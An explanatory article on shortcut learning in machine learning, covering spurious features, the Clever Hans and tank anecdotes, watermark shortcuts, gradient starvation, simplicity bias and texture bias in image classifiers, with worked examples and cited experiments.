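# Shortcut learning, underspecification and causal confusion in machine learning

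## What a shortcut is, and how the idea arose

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model scores well on its test by following a rule its designers did not intend, and then fails when conditions change. The standard example is a program that identifies cows in photographs by detecting grass. Most photographs of cows show grass, so the program can label nearly all of them correctly, but it fails on a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under one name and argued that they are symptoms of a single problem.

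### Training, testing and features

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. For an image classifier the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a label such as "cow". During training, a computer runs the model on examples whose labels it already has and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the right ones. It then adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. Standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

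minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its label, f_θ the model and ℓ the loss. The loss depends only on the model's outputs and the labels, so two rules that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, however differently they work.

A model can reach a low loss by memorizing its training examples, so engineers shuffle the data, train on one part and measure accuracy on the held-out part. Both parts come from the same source, the training distribution. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and a test on the held-out part is an i.i.d. test. Most benchmark scores come from i.i.d. tests.

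The data a model receives after its release seldom come from the same source as its training data. Any difference between the two, such as a new camera or another hospital, is a distribution shift. Whether the model still performs well after the shift depends on which properties of the input, or features, it relies on. A core feature is one that the designers intend the model to use, such as the shape of the cow. A spurious feature, such as the grass, predicts the label in training, but the designers have no reason to expect it to keep doing so in the intended use.

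### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a small example in which the competing rules are all easy to see. The task is to tell whether an image shows a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network trained on these images correctly labelled new ones with the same layout. On a second test set, where the shapes were no longer confined to those corners, its accuracy fell to chance.

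The network had learned where the object was but nothing usable about its appearance. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or by location. Even the location rule requires combining two coordinates, because stars and moons both appear in the top half of the image and in the left half. Which features training favors depends on how networks learn, not on the examples alone. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used location, because it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Changing only the architecture can therefore change the rule learned from the same examples.

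They generalize the example into four nested sets. The widest holds every possible decision rule, most of them useless. Inside it lie the rules that get the training examples right, and inside those the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. Innermost is the intended solution, which keeps working under shifts as well. For the stars and moons, the sets sort the rules like this:

| Rule | Training images | I.i.d. test | Location randomized | Size randomized |
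|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorize each training image | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Read off the location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count the white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Judge the shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The last three rules get the same i.i.d. scores. Only a test with a distribution shift can separate them, and the shift must change the features the rules rely on. A rule that counts pixels, for example, still works when the test only moves the objects.

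### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on i.i.d. test data but fails under a distribution shift the designers care about. An experimenter can measure accuracy in both settings, but the designers have to decide which shifts matter.

Overfitting is the older and more familiar failure. An overfitted model depends on accidents of its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same source, so the ordinary held-out test reveals the problem, and more examples from that source usually help. The test doesn't reveal a shortcut, and the extra data doesn't remove it, because the new pictures of cows have grass in them too. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain systematic biases of this sort.

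A model can also fail under a shift without having learned a shortcut. Suppose a cow classifier does worse on photographs taken at dusk. It may have relied on green backgrounds, or the animals may be too dark to make out, so that even a model using the intended rule would fail. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to change the spurious feature while leaving the core feature intact. If the model's answer changes with the spurious feature, the model was using it.

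In the study of causes, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, explain it with a widely used task in which a model has to sort landbirds from waterbirds, and the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. They say a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and which group it belongs to, so background and label correlate. This correlation exists regardless of the model, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on the background. Shortcuts can also arise without a confounder. If one thing causes another, the effect is a usable sign of the cause, but it becomes misleading when an outside influence breaks the link. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" to mean the spurious feature itself, which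 Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

### The disagreement over "spurious"

The same survey formally defines a shortcut. A task maps a set of input features to a set of target features, and F_relevant is the subset of inputs that matter for solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between an input feature and a target is spurious when the input feature lies outside F_relevant, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some are world-induced, meaning they hold in reality, as with waterbirds and water. Others are sampling-induced and exist only in the collected data, as would happen if a photographer's signature appeared on the waterbird pictures and on none of the landbird pictures.

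Other authors define spurious correlations differently. Steinmann and colleagues report that an earlier survey by Ye and colleagues calls a correlation spurious when the input feature is non-predictive. They object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so its strength should not determine whether it counts as one. The stars and moons example supports this, since location predicts the category perfectly in training. In writing on causality, "spurious" is broader still and can describe any correlation that does not imply causation.

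The choice between the tests of relevance and failure matters in practice when a correlation holds in the world. A bird classifier that only ever sees wild birds in their usual habitats can rely on water in the background and make few errors. It is using a spurious correlation by the test of relevance, but it has not taken a shortcut by the test of failure unless it also has to recognize a duck on a lawn. The formal definition takes F_relevant as given, so whoever applies it must still decide which features the model is meant to use.

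### Hard cases, and the objection to "intended"

An informative background is the mildest of the hard cases. People also use context, and they recognize objects faster in expected surroundings. But Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context harms people's judgments much less than a network's. Using the background is fairly harmless when the model also uses the animal's features, but it becomes a problem when the model relies on the background instead.

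Features that people cannot see are harder to judge. Networks can pick up high-frequency patterns, which are pixel-level variations almost invisible to the human eye, and some of these patterns predict the label well. The definition of a spurious feature does not depend on whether people can see it, so a pattern is not spurious just because no person would use it. A faint texture that tracked a disease in every hospital would be a discovery, and Geirhos and colleagues allow that in medicine designers may want a system to improve on human judgment instead of copying it. The practical worry is that such patterns can vanish when somebody changes the software that resizes the images, and a person who never saw the pattern will not notice that it has gone.

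For some tasks, nobody can write down the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues think this is true of most complex problems. That is why engineers have models learn from examples, but it also means that nobody can compare a model's rule directly with the intended one. Engineers can only run a series of tests, each of which checks one required behavior. A well-designed test can show that a model uses a shortcut, but passing it rules out only one possible shortcut.

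All this depends on which solution is "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had made this point in a 1992 article, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the history of a famous anecdote, quotes. When a network gives an unexpected answer, they wrote, one could equally well say that it had been using a different definition all along and that the difference had only now come to light. On this view, the network that sorts by location found a real regularity and made no error.

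Most of this objection is correct. The network did nothing wrong relative to its training data, and which features are relevant does depend on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if someone wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own characteristics would be spurious. But a purpose can differ between users and still be definite for each of them. Once a hospital has stated where and how it will use a model, we can measure whether the model fails there. This reply to the objection is weaker when nobody stated a purpose beforehand. Designers who work out what they wanted only after watching a failure can call almost any disappointing result a shortcut, so the label is most convincing when the requirement was stated before the test.

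The Dreyfus brothers also drew the stronger conclusion that a network must share the brain's size, architecture and even socialization to generalize as people do. That seems too pessimistic for any one shortcut, since a convolutional network shares very little with a brain and is still immune to the location rule.

### A horse, a legend and a photographer's tag

The phenomenon is older than computers. In the early 1900s a horse in Germany, Clever Hans, answered arithmetic problems correctly by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that he tested the horse in large blinders, with the questioner standing either in view or out of sight. The horse got 89 percent of 56 trials right when it could see the questioner and 6 percent of 35 when it could not. It wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference. The horse was responding to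 a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number.

A loose test can easily miss a shortcut, as an earlier round of trials shows. The owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had at first agreed only to small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had peered over the edge. The horse answered 72 percent of those correctly, compared with 24 percent of the 25 trials in which the questioner was certainly hidden. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which made it appear that the horse got about half its answers right without seeing the questioner, and so needed no visual signal.

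Machine learning has its own founding anecdote about shortcuts, which is probably false. In the usual version, army researchers train a neural network on photographs of woods with and without tanks. The network classifies held-out photographs perfectly but fails on new ones. Somebody then notices that the tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story. Nearly every detail varies, including which pictures were sunny, and none of the versions can be traced to a primary source. In some, the network fails on held-out photographs from the original batch, which would be overfitting rather than shortcut learning.

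The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled suggesting, after a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier, that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No record shows that he was right. The essay connects the talk with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose 1964 paper mentions no such failure. A related report from 1962 describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images.

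Better evidence came in 2011 with *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. According to the summary in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a simple classifier could guess better than chance which of several well-known image collections a picture came from, so each collection had distinctive features. A car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57 percent on that collection and 36 percent on cars from another, PASCAL. The essay reasonably presents the 36 percent as reassuring, since a classifier that had learned only the quirks of ImageNet should have done far worse. The distinctive features show that shortcuts were available, and the 21-point drop may be partly due to harder pictures in PASCAL.

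Researchers later documented a real case of the failure imagined in the tank story. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers with excellent test accuracy on the 2007 edition of PASCAL, which holds 9,963 images. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarizing the local detail of an image. For individual decisions, the researchers computed a heatmap of the pixels that had contributed most. When the network recognized a horse, the heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher-vector classifier's heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the tags were there because a program had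 collected the images from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark.

Heatmaps can mislead, so the researchers got stronger evidence by editing the images. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's decision weakened markedly, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier had "overfitted" the dataset, but it was not overfitted in the strict sense, because it passed the held-out test.

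Most of the horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier must also have recognized horses in other ways. Clustering the heatmaps revealed four strategies. Two used the tag, one used the horse and rider, and one used the hurdles and other surroundings of riding. Clustering also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which identified some aeroplanes by the padding that software adds at the borders to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. A model can evidently use a shortcut alongside sounder rules, and a single accuracy figure averages over all of them.

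### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The classifiers described so far learned from labeled examples. Many current systems start instead with unsupervised learning, in which a model trains without labels for any particular task and produces representations, lists of numbers that summarize each input. Other models then use these representations. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues reported shortcuts at this earlier stage in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They describe this as the first such finding, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects in one branch of unsupervised learning.

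In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using representations from PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to match medical images with their captions. Most of the COVID-negative scans came from a large American archive, while some negatives and all the positives came from a mixed collection on GitHub. Average accuracy over the two classes was 88.6 percent, but it was 75.2 percent on the GitHub scans alone, where the classifier reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative scans (40 percent). That is a small sample, but when the researchers traced why PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive scans as similar, they found that it was responding to written annotations on the images.

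CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives, gave the same result on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent when the researchers inserted a logo into every picture. The logo barely affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn by matching differently cropped views of one photograph, but in pictures of fish they responded to the humans rather than the fish. On a rebalanced set of pictures with humans in them, Barlow Twins dropped from 83.1 to 75.6 percent and SimCLR from 82.2 to 78.6. A comparison model trained with labels lost 2.0 points on that set, so not all of the drop is due to a shortcut.

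Kauffmann and colleagues trace these tendencies to the training method more than to the data. Text in an image helps a model match the image with its caption, and a person in the middle of the frame remains in most crops. This bears on the dispute about intention, because text is a good feature for a caption-matching model and became spurious only when somebody reused the representation for diagnosis. Every later classifier built on that representation can inherit the problem.

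Their experiment on factory inspection shows how a detector can depend on features that people do not see. The detector gives each photograph of a product an anomaly score based on its pixel-by-pixel distance from photographs of flawless items. On five product types, it reached an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. The researchers then changed only the software that shrinks the photographs, replacing a crude method with one that smooths the result. Image quality improved, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent. Part of every anomaly score had come from fine pixel-level variation unrelated to the defect. Smoothing removed that variation and lowered the scores, so the detector passed more defective products as sound.

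## Why gradient training picks some features over others

In the stars and moons example, the network learned location, although shape or size would have brought the training loss equally low, so the explanation must lie in the training procedure. Engineers train most networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes whichever small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each change from a small batch of examples. Many parameter settings would fit the data, and the path training takes affects which one it reaches.

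### Predictivity, availability and simplicity

Three properties affect whether a network uses a feature, and researchers often conflate them. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. Simplicity describes the function that maps the feature to an answer. For example, "yes if the number is positive" is simpler than a rule that alternates between yes and no over five intervals. Doubling a feature's contrast makes it more available without making it more predictive or simplifying the rule for using it.

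Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied predictivity and availability independently. Each example had a core value, whose sign matched the label 90 percent of the time, and a shortcut value, whose sign matched it no more often than that. They multiplied each value by a scale factor, which set its availability, and embedded both in a 100-dimensional input. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, because the two values were correlated. They therefore measured "shortcut bias" as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

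When the features were equally predictive, networks relied on the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they relied on this larger-scale feature, the shortcut, even though it was the worse predictor. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, was enough to produce it.

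Hermann and colleagues also derived the effect for very wide two-layer networks. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with predictivity. In a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity to features 1 and 2 has the same sign as a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂², so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. In a linear network, the difference is always zero. They call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but the proof doesn't establish that. It replaces the exact ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the experiments are better evidence.

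Photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to sort landbirds from waterbirds. The bird predicted the correct label 99 percent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the network's answers came to depend on it far more than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's color all raised accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels.

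But a small feature can also be highly available. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed a single pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The changed pixel had the same position and color in all images of a class, and a search had picked both to stand out from the originals. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.56 percent on unaltered test photographs, compared with 94.01 percent after normal training. A normally trained network classified 99.5 percent of the altered images correctly, so the objects were still recognizable.

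### A worked example with two features

The pull of a large, frequent feature shows up in a calculation small enough to do by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a spurious attribute a, also +1 or −1, equal y in 90 percent of examples. The input is

x = (1·y, 2·a)

Suppose a logistic regression model is trained on examples with two features. The core feature x₁ always has the same sign as the label y, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature x₂ is twice as large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label in 90 percent of examples. The model computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of the score. The margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Under gradient descent, each example changes the weights in proportion to yx/(1 + e^m), so examples that the model already gets right by a wide margin have little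 effect.

Training starts at w = (0, 0), where all margins are zero and all examples push with force ½. For a majority example, in which the attribute matches the label, yx is (1, 2). For a minority example it is (1, −2). The average direction is

0.9·(1, 2) + 0.1·(1, −2) = (1, 1.6)

A first step of size 2 sets the weights to exactly (1, 1.6), and the margins become

majority: 1·1 + 1.6·2 = 4.2
minority: 1·1 − 1.6·2 = −2.2

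After one step the model is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example, although the input contains a perfect feature.

A majority example now pushes with force 0.015 and a minority example with force 0.90, so the minority has more total influence despite being outnumbered nine to one. The next steps are smaller, and they reduce the spurious weight and raise the core weight. The minority examples are classified correctly once the core weight is more than twice the spurious weight. If training continues indefinitely, the core weight keeps growing while the spurious weight settles near 0.55, where the two groups' pushes on it cancel. The direction of w therefore approaches (1, 0).

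This is the maximum-margin direction, the weight vector of length 1 that makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. When some linear rule fits all the training data, gradient descent on this loss always converges to that direction. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses this known result in its analysis. In this example, the model relies on the shortcut only temporarily, but it would still rely on it if training stopped early.

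Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for wide neural networks. Minority examples have negative expected margins for an initial period whenever the spurious feature's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the majority's share of the data. The worked example meets this condition if we take strength to be the square of a feature's scale, since 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 exceeds 1. They also tracked a network during training on the bird pictures and found that its response to the background alone converged much faster than its response to the bird alone.

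### How a large network keeps the shortcut

With two input dimensions, the model can fit the minority examples only by using the core feature. A large network can instead memorize them. Sagawa and colleagues analyzed a linear model whose input also contains a great many dimensions of random noise. Each example has its own noise vector, and in so many dimensions these vectors are nearly perpendicular. The model can in effect memorize an example by putting weight along its noise vector, which corrects the answer on that example and changes almost nothing else.

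The maximum-margin solution fits every example by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. Memorizing examples makes the weights larger, so this solution tends toward the rule with the fewest exceptions to memorize. One simulation had 3,000 training examples, 90 percent of them in the majority group, and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one. The stated noise levels imply that even the best core-only rule would misclassify about 16 percent of the examples and so have to memorize about 480. The shortcut, which uses the spurious feature, has to memorize only the 300 minority examples.

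The limit that corrected the minority in the two-feature example now has the opposite effect. The large model gets every minority training example right but fails on new ones, because their noise is different. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error on the worst-off group is at least two-thirds in an extreme case, where the spurious feature is clean and at most about one example in 2,000 comes from the minority. In their experiments, larger models had a higher worst-group error when training gave rare groups extra weight, while under standard training the error was high at every size.

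### Gradient starvation

Because of the shrinking force in the worked example, a training example that the model already gets right by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to later steps. It therefore does little to help the model learn the other features it contains. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for the case where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones in this way.

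Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. They approximate a wide network as a linear function of its parameters and break its behavior into separate features, each with a strength s and a final response z, meaning how much the trained network uses the feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing the strength of feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2:

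dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this happens when training minimizes cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss used in the worked example.

In a demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network learned the line and ignored the vertical coordinate, even though the line passed very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimizer and several common forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

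If starvation is the cause, limiting the network's confidence should help, because the examples would then keep contributing to the gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs and tested it on handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They tinted the digits so that color matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. The network scored 23.7 percent on the test with standard training and 68.4 percent with the penalty, where shape alone could give at most 75. Both networks had learned the color, since both scored 9.4 percent when the digits were blanked out and only color remained. The penalized network had also learned the shapes and was less confident about color. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers tuned the penalty on the reversed-color images.

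### Digits stacked on photographs

Starvation should be most severe when a simple feature is right on every example, because there are no exceptions to push the network toward other features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such a dataset by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class showed a zero above a car, and every image in the other showed a one above a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The photographs are harder to classify than the digits, but GoogLeNet reached 95.4 percent accuracy on them alone.

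To find out which half of the image the networks used, the researchers replaced one half at test time with a random choice from either class. Accuracy fell to chance in all four architectures when the digits were randomized, but when the photographs were randomized, accuracy did not change and the networks' confidence stayed essentially the same. Shah and colleagues call this complete reliance on the simplest feature extreme simplicity bias, although later work found that such networks do encode the harder feature internally. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the stacked-image test and found that longer training did not remove the bias.

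A digit is intuitively simpler than a truck, but the difference is hard to measure, so Shah and colleagues also used artificial data. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A "linear" feature, with one class on each side of a threshold, needs one piece. A "7-slab" feature, on which the classes alternate over seven intervals, needs six. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one linear feature that predicted the label correctly 95 percent of the time and many 7-slab features that always did. The networks relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95 percent on an i.i.d. test. Without the linear feature, the same networks learned the 7-slab features and scored 100 percent.

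The networks therefore favored the simpler feature over the more predictive one, which hurt their performance even without a distribution shift. They also scored above 98 percent on their training data, which is more than the linear feature alone allows, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions to that feature, much as Sagawa's large models do.

All of this evidence comes from artificial or partly artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is because the field had no general definition of a feature, and stacked images avoid that problem. Natural photographs do not divide as neatly into separate features, so "extreme" bias on stacked images does not imply that a network trained on ordinary pictures ignores everything but the background.

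### Optimizer, loss or architecture

Researchers disagree about which part of training produces the bias. In *Don't Blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli and colleagues (2023) attribute it to gradient training with the cross-entropy loss. The digit experiment of Pezeshki and colleagues supports the view that the loss is partly responsible, since changing only the loss made the network use shape.

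Other researchers point to the architecture. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reports that Teney and colleagues (2024) found that untrained networks with random weights already tend to compute functions of a particular complexity, and that this depends on properties such as the activation function. It also cites work in which optimizers that use no gradients reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's, so the bias toward functions that generalize cannot come from gradient descent alone. Hermann and colleagues' results on depth and activations fit this view, because their experiments kept the data fixed and changed only the network.

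The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a faster optimizer used to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. An update to a layer of a network is a matrix, which can be split into independent directions of different sizes. Gradient descent moves furthest along the largest, while Muon makes all the sizes approximately equal. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, and a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate.

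Earlier papers had concluded that this makes Muon less vulnerable to shortcuts. Dragutinović and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with one added bright pixel, whose position indicated the label. A convolutional network can use this position if its last layers treat positions separately. They measured the highest accuracy each network reached during training when tested on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it learned the digit's shape first and the pixel later, whereas Muon learned both from the beginning. When the pixel was bright, it became the strongest feature, so SGD learned it first and Muon did better.

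These results are compatible. Each experiment changed one part of training and held the others fixed, so it shows that this part matters without ruling out effects from the others. The pixel experiment is also evidence against any general ranking of optimizers by their resistance to shortcuts, because changing the data reversed the order.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

The previous section noted that extra data from the same source does not usually remove a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a theory of when it does. They treat learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible to a person who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a prediction rule and then correct its errors. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every rule,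 the expected length of the message is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per label because the rule predicts imperfectly)

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. The theory predicts that a network will use whichever rule gives the shortest total. Here are three rules for the bird task, with invented costs:

| Rule | Bits to describe | Extra bits per label | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 50,000 | Total, N = 1,000,000 |
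|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0.2 | **300** | 10,100 | 200,100 |
| The bird's features | 1,100 | 0.1 | 1,200 | **6,100** | 101,100 |
| Every cue, including signs of where the photo was taken | 21,100 | 0 | 21,100 | 21,100 | **21,100** |

With little data, the model favors the background because it is simpler to describe. Above 10,000 examples, the bird's features improve predictions enough to outweigh their longer description. Above 200,000, the same tradeoff favors learning intricate cues that identify the place and its local habits, and the model may then fail in a new place. In this theory, a model is robust only when the amount of training data is between a lower and an upper limit.

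In this theory, more data favors the core feature only if it predicts better than the shortcut within the training distribution. In the stacked images, both halves predict the label perfectly or almost perfectly, so no amount of data would justify the extra bits needed to use the photograph. By contrast, photographs of cows on beaches would favor learning the shape of a cow. The noisy linear feature of Shah and colleagues is a harder case for the theory, which implies that the networks would have switched to the slabs if they had seen enough examples.

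Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on tinted digits with an added watermark and report that networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a rule exactly, so the researchers estimated it from how a network learns. The theory is more convincing about which way networks switch than about how many examples they need to do so.

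### When simple functions generalize better

Many researchers credit the same bias with the success of neural networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples and could memorize every example. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that when the training and test data share the same dominant features, gradient starvation keeps the network from learning weaker features that would only lead it to overfit. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models, some use of a spurious feature can even lower the error on an i.i.d. test.

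A preference for simple solutions can also help under distribution shift, when the simplest solution is a structure that all the cases share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input formats and seven output formats. Every pairing used the same underlying mapping from four numbers to four vectors, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training pairings perfectly. The network trained with SGD learned the shared mapping and was also right on the unseen pairings, while the one trained with simplified Muon memorized each training pairing separately and failed on the unseen ones.

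## Shortcuts in photographs and medical images

To measure which features a network uses in an ordinary photograph, an experimenter first has to separate the object's outline, surface and surroundings. Researchers still disagree about how to isolate texture, the fine, repeating pattern of a surface such as fur or brick.

### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures whose shape and texture belong to different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. There were 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, covering 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the test had correctly classified the source pictures. People saw an image for 300 milliseconds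 and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers set aside answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. The networks, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, mostly classified images by texture. AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

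The same architecture can learn to favor shape over texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. This network had a shape bias of 81 percent and was more robust to most kinds of image distortion, though not to blur. Another experiment suggests why ordinary training had not produced such a network. A model that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0 percent of the time, so small details are often sufficient for this benchmark. The same design scored 10.0 percent when trained and tested on the repainted pictures.

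### Objections to the forced choice

The cue-conflict test became the standard way to measure texture bias, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that it is biased toward texture when given to networks and toward shape when given to people. The style transfer used to make the test images copies color and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, which favors texture because a convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. A more basic objection is that a network can classify a cue-conflict image by one cue because that cue is conspicuous, even if the network hardly needs it in an ordinary photograph.

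Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the images are hard to recognize. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could answer with any class, they named the shape on 4 percent of the images and the texture on 21 percent, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither. People's agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, since a network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent.

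Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They altered 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They disrupted global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to gray. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names.

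| Share of original accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape disrupted | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape disrupted | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture reduced | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Color removed | 100% | 92% | 95% |

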